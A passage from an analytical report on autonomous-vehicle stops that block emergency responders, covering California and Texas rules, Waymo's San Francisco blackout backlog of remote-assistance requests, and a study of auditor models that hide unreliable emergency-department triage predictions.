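The April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016 has no such floor, and under its notes, stopping within the car's current path of travel is one way to achieve a minimal risk condition. Smith expects the term to become "mitigated risk condition", a change he calls unfortunate. A new edition would not automatically change the law in California or Texas, the two states with the most relevant rules, because both cite the 2021 edition by date.

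A floor that excluded every stop in a live lane could do harm, because it would give engineers a reason to make cars pull over whenever possible, as Cruise's car did. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids this problem. A careful driver who has just hit someone stays put, so a robotaxi that did the same would pass. A robotaxi that sat at a dark traffic signal for ten minutes would fail, because a careful driver treats the signal as a four-way stop and then goes.

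The comparison with a human driver is harder to use in advance, because engineers must write down what a human would do in each situation before they can test a car against it. The 2022 Stanford proposal helps by distinguishing attainable from expected conditions, which separates a car that could not have done better from one that should have.

### California: answer in 30 seconds, order cars out in two minutes

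California now treats a badly placed stop as the company's fault, although its rules deal mostly with what happens after the car has stopped. The California DMV announced the rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to provide access to manual override systems.

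The 30-second limit covers the time until someone responds. The announcement sets no deadline for moving the car, and moving it was what mattered in Austin.

Local emergency officials can also send an electronic geofencing message that closes an area to driverless cars. A company that receives the message has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department reworded its definition of the area to match the state's vehicle code after commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the code. The definition now refers to the company's duty to issue the instruction to leave.

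The orders should work well for keeping cars out of a scene, because they don't depend on the car recognising a flare or a fire hose. They do little about a frozen car, which may be unable to follow them. They also don't take effect immediately. If a dispatcher needs three minutes to define the area and the company takes the full two minutes it is allowed, cars can keep arriving for five minutes, and the first ambulance may have reached the scene by then.

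Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). ABC7 News's *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, as saying that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He sees some merit in the argument that recording violations is enough of an incentive. The department has a much stronger incentive in its power to restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it may drive, as the freeway ban showed.

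### The 30-minute penalty

A second California law, SB 1246, will let city attorneys and county counsels sue for certain violations, with the penalties going to the city or county that brings the case, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Smith has argued that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles, and the penalties would recover a little of that cost.

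The penalty for blocking emergency work applies after 30 minutes. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), which analyzes the June version of the bill, lists penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives a maximum of $10,000 for the signed law.

A 30-minute threshold is far too long to protect a patient with a gunshot wound. A brief stop like the one in Austin would probably carry no penalty in California, and even the Redwood City car, which stopped for "approximately" 30 minutes, might avoid one. The threshold makes more sense as a way to penalise a company that leaves its car in the way and sends nobody.

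The penalty is also small relative to Waymo's revenue. If the average fare is $20, Waymo's half a million weekly trips bring in about $10 million, so a $10,000 penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue.

The law's technical requirement for vehicles without manual controls may achieve more. Remote staff must be able to move such a vehicle as an emergency worker directs, turn it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that the worker can push it aside. These options cover both Austin, where the car had to move, and the Cruise collision, where it had to stay still.

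A bill in Congress would apply similar deadlines nationally. Fischer reports that the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced after NHTSA's nonbinding letter, includes a hotline with a 30-second response deadline, a two-minute deadline for complying with geofencing notices, and civil penalties. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards.

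### Texas: any stable stop will do

Texas regulates the same cars much less strictly. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision. The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop, so a robotaxi that stops across a street and blocks an ambulance can meet it.

Since 28 May 2026, almost three months after the Austin shooting, Texas has required companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to have state authorisation, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). To get it, a company must state in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a system failure. It must also give the state's public safety department a plan that tells first responders how to reach a support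 specialist and how to move or tow the vehicle. The law sets no response time for the specialist. The motor vehicle department must approve any complete application, and the authorisation does not expire.

Police can still cite the company if the stop breaks a traffic law. Suspending a company on safety grounds is much harder. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) must find that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation "has resulted in or is likely to result in" serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) uses a slightly looser test, that the operation "could" result in such an injury.

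Blocking an ambulance might meet either test, since delayed treatment can cause death or permanent damage. But the department would have to link a few minutes' delay to a likely injury, and the car may have no defect except in how it selects a place to stop. Cities can't act if the department doesn't, because the law bars them from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

An advantage of the Texas approach is that companies face one set of rules across the state, and a regulator cannot shut down a service over a traffic jam. The weakness is that a bad stop counts as a safety problem only if it causes serious injury or is likely to.

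### What the crash figures cover

The case against stopping rests mostly on individual incidents, while crash data from tens of millions of miles favour the robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, although the uncertainty range is wide, at 39 to 99 per cent, because there were so few of these crashes.

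Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. The data end in January 2025, before the company offered freeway rides to the public and before the incidents of 2026. Still, differences in reporting alone would not easily explain reductions this large.

The study counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. If in-lane stops regularly led to serious rear-end collisions, they would push up Waymo's overall injury rate, which is low. So on city streets, collisions with stopped Waymo cars do not seem to cause many injuries.

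Crash statistics, however, don't include patients harmed because a robotaxi delayed their ambulance. As a rough calculation, suppose a fleet prevents three injury crashes per million miles, and one in 20 blocked emergency responses leads to an injury of similar severity. The fleet would then have to block 60 responses per million miles to cancel its safety benefit. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average five miles each, that would be 150 blocked responses a week, and fire departments would very likely have noticed that many.

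Driverless fleets therefore probably prevent much more harm than their stops cause. But this overall benefit doesn't make stopping in a live lane a safe default, because a company could keep the lower crash rate and still have its cars stop in safer places.

### The missing count

No public figure exists for harmful stops per mile. Passenger services in California already report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission, but there is no public count of how often a car stopped where it blocked somebody. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles collects reports of crashes, and the agency's July letter mentions only "multiple instances" of interference.

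The DMV's April rules begin to fill the gap by requiring companies to report "vehicle immobilizations" as well as miles travelled. The definition covers only cars operating without a driver and refers to manual intervention, such as a human driving the car away, so it may miss a car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes and then leaves by itself. After SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028, it will add quarterly data on obstructions and on requests from emergency officials, and the DMV will have to publish summaries.

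Even a complete count would need a comparable figure for human drivers. They also block ambulances, by double-parking or freezing at the sound of a siren, and there is no established rate per mile for that either. Until someone measures both, a city can compare robotaxis with human drivers on crashes but not on how often they get in the way.

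## Does human help arrive in time?

When a robotaxi stops and requests help, the time it blocks the street depends largely on how soon a person answers. On an ordinary day, someone answers within seconds, and the car drives on before most of the people behind it notice. But the car can get remote assistance only when someone is free to answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before the car crosses. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to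 its current scale.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission:

1. **12 noon.** The first signals went dark. For several hours the cars crossed them without notable trouble.
2. **3 p.m.** Waymo began to call some cars back, because its own facilities had lost power.
3. **5 p.m.** Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant replied.
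4. **5.55 p.m.** Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or send them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to collect the car. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so at least three-quarters of the crossings probably involved no long stop.

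The remaining stops did harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a 2 March 2026 city hearing on the blackout that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that video at the hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

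City staff could not get through to Waymo either. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. California's newer rules require an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests, so the backup channel failed for the same reason as the main one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had to call Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

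Emergency workers moved cars themselves during the blackout, as they did after the Austin shooting and the Redwood City fire. Waymo knows of two such cases from the blackout, while the city's emergency director described her staff as the "default roadside assistance" for many stalled cars.

At a state conference in January, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It claimed then that its stoppage data were confidential, but released them three weeks later. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the public count does not distinguish two-minute stops from 40-minute ones.

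### Why the answers came late

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile-phone connection. Smith, writing within days of the blackout, speculated about this and two other explanations: the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were too many for its staff. Waymo's account suggests that its staff were overloaded. The high share of cars that drove on without having to be retrieved also fits a backlog better than a lost connection, though coverage may have failed in places.

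Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, called the event an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He saw no sign that the cars' software had broken down. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

Koopman's reading is convincing, because the cars did what their engineers had programmed them to do. Each car waited for an answer, which is harmless when only one does it, but nobody had prepared for hundreds waiting at once. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after the surge began. Its representatives told the hearing that they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E, the power company, had been too optimistic about when power would return. Suspending service earlier would also have stranded more people on an evening when the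 city's trains were running reduced service.

### How a backlog grows

Requests for human help can back up quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute for half an hour, the backlog grows by 20 every minute during that time. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published its own.

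| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

After four minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough for California to count it. The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 20 a minute after half an hour, the assistants need another 30 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests.

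This simple queue overstates the backlog, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals and so sends no new requests. Suppose the 60 requests a minute come from a fleet of 800 moving cars. As cars stop, the rate falls, until about 533 are still moving and sending 40 requests a minute. The queue then levels off, with about 267 cars, a third of the fleet, blocking the streets for nearly seven minutes each.

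### One cause, hundreds of requests

A company usually plans its staffing from an average day, when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a lorry unloading. If 800 cars together send an average of 20 independent requests a minute, the number in any given minute has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. Twenty assistants, who together can clear 40 requests a minute, then seem more than enough. Requests would exceed 40 in roughly one minute a month, and the assistants would catch up almost at once.

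During a blackout, every car in the area encounters the same problem, so requests for help are no longer independent. A city that loses power every few years is close to certain to see sixty requests in a minute at some point. The staffing plan doesn't allow for this, because if requests were independent, sixty in a minute would be nine standard deviations above the average and practically impossible.

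Combining the staff of several cities helps when only one of them has a blackout, but much less when a faulty software update disrupts cars everywhere on the same morning.

Stuck cars also create new requests. Residents saw five Waymo cars crowding one intersection during the blackout, and Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other. A car behind a stationary robotaxi may need help to get round it. Suppose dark signals alone produce 30 requests a minute, and each request leads on average to r more:

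total requests per minute = 30 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.2, the total is 37.5, which the 20 assistants can handle. If r is 0.4, the same number of dark signals produces a total of 50, and a backlog forms. The threshold is r = 0.25. Longer waits probably raise r, because a car obstructs more vehicles the longer it stands still.

As Smith points out, the order in which assistants answer requests matters. If the first car in a row is waiting for an answer, the fifth can't move even if an assistant answers it. A system that treats each request separately can therefore waste assistants' time on blocked cars.

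### Who answers the requests

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to reveal how often their vehicles need help. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate whether they employ enough assistants.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout area had sent one request at the same moment, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the 70 assistants would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. This assumes that they were all qualified for the task and ignored every other city.

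The companies differ in where their assistants work and in what a vehicle does without them. The table shows one-way signal delays.

| Company | Location of assistants | Delay | If the connection or reply fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | Not described |
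| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Comes to a controlled stop |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Goes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Not described |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Looks for a place to pull over |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Can pull over by itself |

Markey's office criticises the variation in these delays and cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters for Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but it matters much less for advice to a car stopped at a junction. The 15-minute wait in the queue example is 3,600 times as long as Waymo's delay from abroad, so a shortage of available assistants is a far more serious problem than a slow connection.

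Remote assistants' qualifications and working hours also vary. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than US licences. Waymo gives the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision, to an entirely US-based team. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. No federal standard covers these practices. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate them, though he accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

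### When the assistant is wrong

A remote assistant can answer quickly and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account is from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary.

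Markey's office wonders whether the assistant had a US licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against using overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to be the cause, because the stop arms stayed out. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The case also exposes a gap in the companies' main assurance, that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A car can use its sensors to reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in the way, but it cannot check the answer to a question that its own system could not resolve. In Austin the car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, and the answer led it to commit a violation. Engineers could require a second person to confirm any answer that would make the car less cautious, but this would double the work for those requests and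 be hardest to provide during a surge.

Remote assistance works better when the car can safely wait. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The child had minor injuries. The car had already stopped by then, so the assistant's speed did not affect the collision.

### Handing over to a driver in the car

Level 3 cars defer to a person who is already in the driver's seat, so there is no queue for help. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and to monitor whether the driver is available from signs such as eye and head movements.

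On average, ten seconds is enough for a first reaction. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and when alerted by a sound or vibration rather than by a visual signal alone.

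The slowest drivers matter most for a safety limit, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at motorway speed when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. In both conditions the slowest driver took more than 20 seconds, over twice the ten seconds that the regulation guarantees. People might well respond faster in an emergency, but designers can't assume that they will.

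These times also end when the driver takes control, well before normal driving resumes. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in another simulator that people needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Drivers who take over quickly may also do it badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but generally handled the situation worse. A review of 51 experiments by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found only weak evidence that shorter warnings impair performance. It found clearer evidence that performance suffers when drivers have been doing something else, especially an activity that uses the same abilities as driving, such as reading, which occupies the eyes.

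Most of this research used simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody and participants expect something to happen, whereas a driver on a real motorway may have gone weeks without a request to take over. Ten seconds is therefore reasonable for a planned exit, but too short to be the main protection against a hazard the car detects late.

### Shortening the wait

The most direct way to relieve an overloaded assistance team is to send it fewer requests. In the queue example, cutting requests by a third, from 60 to 40 a minute, prevents the backlog just as effectively as hiring ten more assistants. Waymo has chosen this approach and can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark traffic signals with fewer confirmation checks.

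But the company introduced those checks for safety, and dark junctions are more chaotic than ordinary ones. Police directed traffic by hand at some of them during the blackout. A car that proceeds more decisively because its software treats the junction as a four-way stop may fail to detect an officer, much as the car in recall 26E087 moved off when traffic hid the officer who had stopped it.

Fewer requests for one kind of remote help do not guarantee fewer requests overall. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, but it does not say whether the total number fell.

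Answering the most harmful stops first doesn't shorten the average wait, but it can keep ambulances from being delayed. If 30 of the 600 waiting cars are on routes that emergency vehicles need, 20 assistants can answer those 30 within a minute. To identify those cars, they need live information from the city's dispatchers. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but gave no details.

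A default action for when no reply comes puts a firm limit on the wait. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes a safety requirement that the lorry carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself if no assistant responds. Markey's office published that letter with those from the other six companies. In its own letter, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers, and that they look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. Neither provision helped the cars that waited at dark signals, because the connection worked but the answer was late.

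If each car in the queue example waits one minute for an answer and then crosses as it would at any four-way stop, provided its sensors show the way is clear, the backlog levels off at about 60 cars. From then on, a third of the cars cross without an answer. But the right default depends on the question. A car that is unsure about a school bus should stay stopped until the assistant answers, however long that takes.

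Withdrawing the fleet early limits the backlog. If the operator acts after ten minutes and requests fall to 20 a minute, the queue peaks at 200 instead of 600 and clears in ten minutes instead of 30. But a car on its way to the depot still has to cross dark signals, so it should park nearby and return later. Waymo eventually did this, and it now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Zoox's approach is better suited to surprises because it responds to the workload whatever the cause.

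The next surge may well have a different cause. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and Waymo cars stuck in the gridlock trapped shuttle buses. The signals were not the problem, and the report does not mention a backlog of requests. Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove, before they deploy at scale, that they can clear disabled cars from traffic lanes and handle surges in traffic and demand.

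Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, had already called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A regulator could test both with a drill in which several hundred parked cars request help at once, and measure how long the last car waits.

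## What happens when a triage model stays silent?

A robotaxi that requests help may have to wait for an assistant, but in an emergency department, a nurse ranks each patient whether or not the software produces a score, and a doctor later decides whether to admit them. Hiding a prediction therefore helps only if the nurse and doctor decide better without it.

Clinicians sometimes do better without a prediction, because they tend to follow bad advice along with good. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the biased model also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. But an ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points, and hiding every prediction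 would have lost that gain.

### A simulation at two hospitals

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could hide only the bad predictions in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They used past emergency department visits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where the team is based, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The triage data covered about 60,000 patients at Vanderbilt and 394,000 in Boston.

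The team studied two decisions. At triage, one model predicted whether the patient would enter intensive care within 24 hours or die during the visit. At discharge, another predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days. Both used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

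1. The team trained the model on three-quarters of the records.
2. It then trained an auditor, a further model that predicts which of the first model's predictions are unreliable.
3. On the remaining quarter of the records, the auditor hid the predictions it classed as unreliable.
4. Simulated clinicians responded to the predictions that remained visible.
5. The team repeated all this 30 times with different splits of the records.

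Brown and colleagues compared three auditors. The first used logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict errors from the model's probability, its uncertainty and the clinician's judgement. The second used decision trees to predict errors, and the third used decision trees to predict high uncertainty instead.

The simulated clinicians started from what real staff had decided, which was the Emergency Severity Index level at triage and the choice to admit or send home at discharge. They then followed two rules:

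- **Which patients.** They always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it one time in five.
- **Which direction.** They accepted a prediction only if it put the patient at higher risk than they had. At triage, this moved a patient from level 2 to level 1, or from levels 3 to 5 up to level 2. At discharge, it meant admitting someone the doctor had planned to send home.

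Both rules draw on earlier research into how clinicians respond to computer alerts, and an emergency physician on the team advised on them. Changing the one-in-five figure made little difference to the results.

### Who was the better judge

The study measures performance mainly by AUROC, the chance that a patient who had the bad outcome ranks above one who did not, with a tie counting as half.

Ties affect the nurses' AUROC because nurses have only five levels to choose from. Suppose they place 60 per cent of critical patients and 30 per cent of other patients at level 2, and everyone else at level 3. If we pair a random critical patient with a random other patient, the critical patient ranks higher 42 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7), and the two tie 46 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.42 + 0.23, or 0.65. A model that gives each patient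 a percentage has few ties, so part of its advantage may come from its finer scale.

| Decision and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

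At triage, the model ranked patients better than the nurses did, and hiding some of its predictions lost most of that benefit. At discharge, the doctors did better than the model. Showing them every prediction lowered their performance to roughly the model's level, and hiding some predictions recovered most or all of the loss.

Withholding therefore helps where the human is the better judge, but in those cases the hospital could also just switch the model off. The best auditor at Vanderbilt improved on the doctors alone by only 0.009, and in Boston the doctors did worse with each of the three auditors than they did without a model. Suppression is useful only if clinicians are better on some patients and the model is better on others, and if the auditor can separate the two groups.

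An auditor can also hide far too many predictions. Brown and colleagues built an artificial model that looked up the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Showing all its predictions at Vanderbilt triage gave an AUROC of 0.941. One of the auditors reduced this to 0.772, the same as for nurses alone, apparently by hiding almost every prediction that could have helped.

The comparison is also harsher on nurses than it looks. *Drinking from the Holy Grail* (2024), a review of triage systems by Ingielewicz, Rychlik and Sieminski, explains that the Emergency Severity Index assigns levels 3 to 5 largely by how many resources, such as tests, a patient will need. The simulation instead scored nurses on who would die or need intensive care. It also counted patients as over-triaged if prompt treatment saved them, as in Raita and colleagues' data.

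The discharge figures have a similar problem, because a doctor who admits a patient is not really forecasting a return within 30 days. The most important limitation is that no clinician took part. Nurses might trust the system less once they noticed that it sometimes gave no score.

### Warnings that are probably wrong but worth showing

An auditor that predicts errors hides any prediction that is probably wrong. This is often a bad criterion for triage. Suppose the model flags a patient as critical and the nurse disagrees. With the earlier penalties of 50 for a missed critical patient and 1 for a false alarm, a warning that the nurse follows does more good than harm if its chance of being right is above about 2 per cent. So a warning with a 30 per cent chance of being right is well worth showing, even though it is probably wrong. Fewer than a third of the alerts in the test by Wu and colleagues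 were correct, so an auditor that hid every alert with less than an even chance of being right would have hidden most of them.

The rule is different for predictions that lower a patient's urgency. They should be almost certain before anyone sees them, because a patient loses urgent care if a nurse follows a wrong one. Brown and colleagues' simulated clinicians ignored these predictions. A hospital could do the same by having its software show only scores that raise a patient's urgency, and it would not need an auditor to do so.

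Brown and colleagues built on a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which did use real clinicians. Forty of them each read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with a model's diagnosis and once without it, at least two weeks apart. The model raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Across 8,000 readings, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and turned 132 right ones into wrong ones.

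The team then calculated the effect of withholding the model's prediction on the 16 scans where its output was in a range that misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrections only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265, or about 9 per cent. The screen had already marked low-confidence diagnoses in a warning colour, but clinicians still followed some of the wrong ones. In interviews, they denied that the model had misled them.

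This is better evidence than a simulation with invented clinicians, but it has the same gap as the newer study. Wang and colleagues assumed that a clinician who saw no diagnosis from the model would answer as they had in the round without a model. The lack of a diagnosis carried no information in that round, because there was no model to give one. In a hospital where the model usually gives a diagnosis, a missing one may influence the clinician's decision.

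### When silence looks like reassurance

An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because their automated aid did not detect it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of bias in hiring, cites this definition from Mosier and colleagues and notes that much of the early research came from aviation and healthcare.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients. It raises an alert for 100 and finds a low risk for 800, of whom 2 per cent turn out to be critical. It withholds its prediction for the other 100, of whom 15 per cent are critical. If the screen is blank for both the low-risk patients and those without a prediction, a nurse can't tell the two groups apart. A nurse who takes every blank screen to mean low risk will be slow to see the 15 critical patients for whom the model withheld a prediction.

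A message such as "no score: assess as usual" makes it clear that the model has withheld its prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the nurse will assess the patient more carefully. In the study of selective prediction described earlier, clinicians new to AI missed more cases when they knew that the system had withheld its prediction.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that users may start to ignore a score that appears only some of the time, or may trust the visible scores too much if they learn that the system hides its mistakes. Too much trust would become dangerous if the patient population changed and nobody retrained the auditor, which would then let bad predictions through to people who had stopped checking them. The team proposes measuring these effects directly in a trial with three groups of patients, one with every prediction shown, one with some hidden and one with no model.

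### Which patients get no score

An auditor may learn that a model performs badly for one group and hide most of its predictions for that group. If the model is better than the nurses overall, those patients lose a benefit that others receive.

Brown and colleagues checked for unfairness by comparing error rates between white and other patients, between men and everyone else, and between people under 50 and those who were older. Their measure is:

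½ × (difference in true-positive rates) + ½ × (difference in false-positive rates)

Suppose nurses and software together catch 80 per cent of critical patients in one group and 70 per cent in another, and raise false alarms for 20 per cent of non-critical patients in the first group and 16 per cent in the second. The measure is then 0.07, which is half the gap in detection rates (0.05) plus half the gap in false alarm rates (0.02). It would be zero if both groups had the same error rates.

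With the realistic models, hiding some predictions was usually fairer than showing them all, and the feared harm did not appear. But when clinicians judged better than the model, they were at least as fair without it.

These results are reassuring but incomplete, because the measure compares final decisions, not how often each group gets a score. A hospital can check that by counting how often the system withholds a score for each group. The results also depend on the acceptance rules. The simulated clinicians always accepted a higher-risk prediction for elderly patients and those with several illnesses, so withholding a correct warning harmed these patients most.

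### How long a patient can wait for review

If a model defers a patient, somebody has to look at them before the delay does harm. Triage systems already set limits that could serve as deadlines. Ingielewicz and colleagues list the longest time a patient should wait for a doctor:

| Priority | Australian scale | Canadian scale | Manchester system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | At once | At once |
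| 2 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |

Suppose a nurse gives a patient priority 3, and the model would have moved them to priority 2 but stays silent. The permitted wait is then 20 minutes longer than at priority 2 on the Australian scale, and 50 minutes longer in the Manchester system. The risk is greatest in the middle of the scale. Ingielewicz and colleagues report that triage systems identify priorities 1, 2 and 5 precisely but are less precise for 3 and 4, which usually include the most patients, some of whom need urgent treatment.

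As a safeguard, the Canadian scale requires staff to reassess waiting patients at intervals that match their priority, such as after 30 minutes for a patient at priority 3. A department could apply the same rule to any patient without a score, with a shorter interval if the model was close to raising an alert. However, the extra checks take up nurses' time, which is scarcest when the department is busy.

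### A cardiac arrest on the phone

Staff who answer emergency calls have fewer ways to check, because they can't see the patient and someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports that during the first call, staff fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital.

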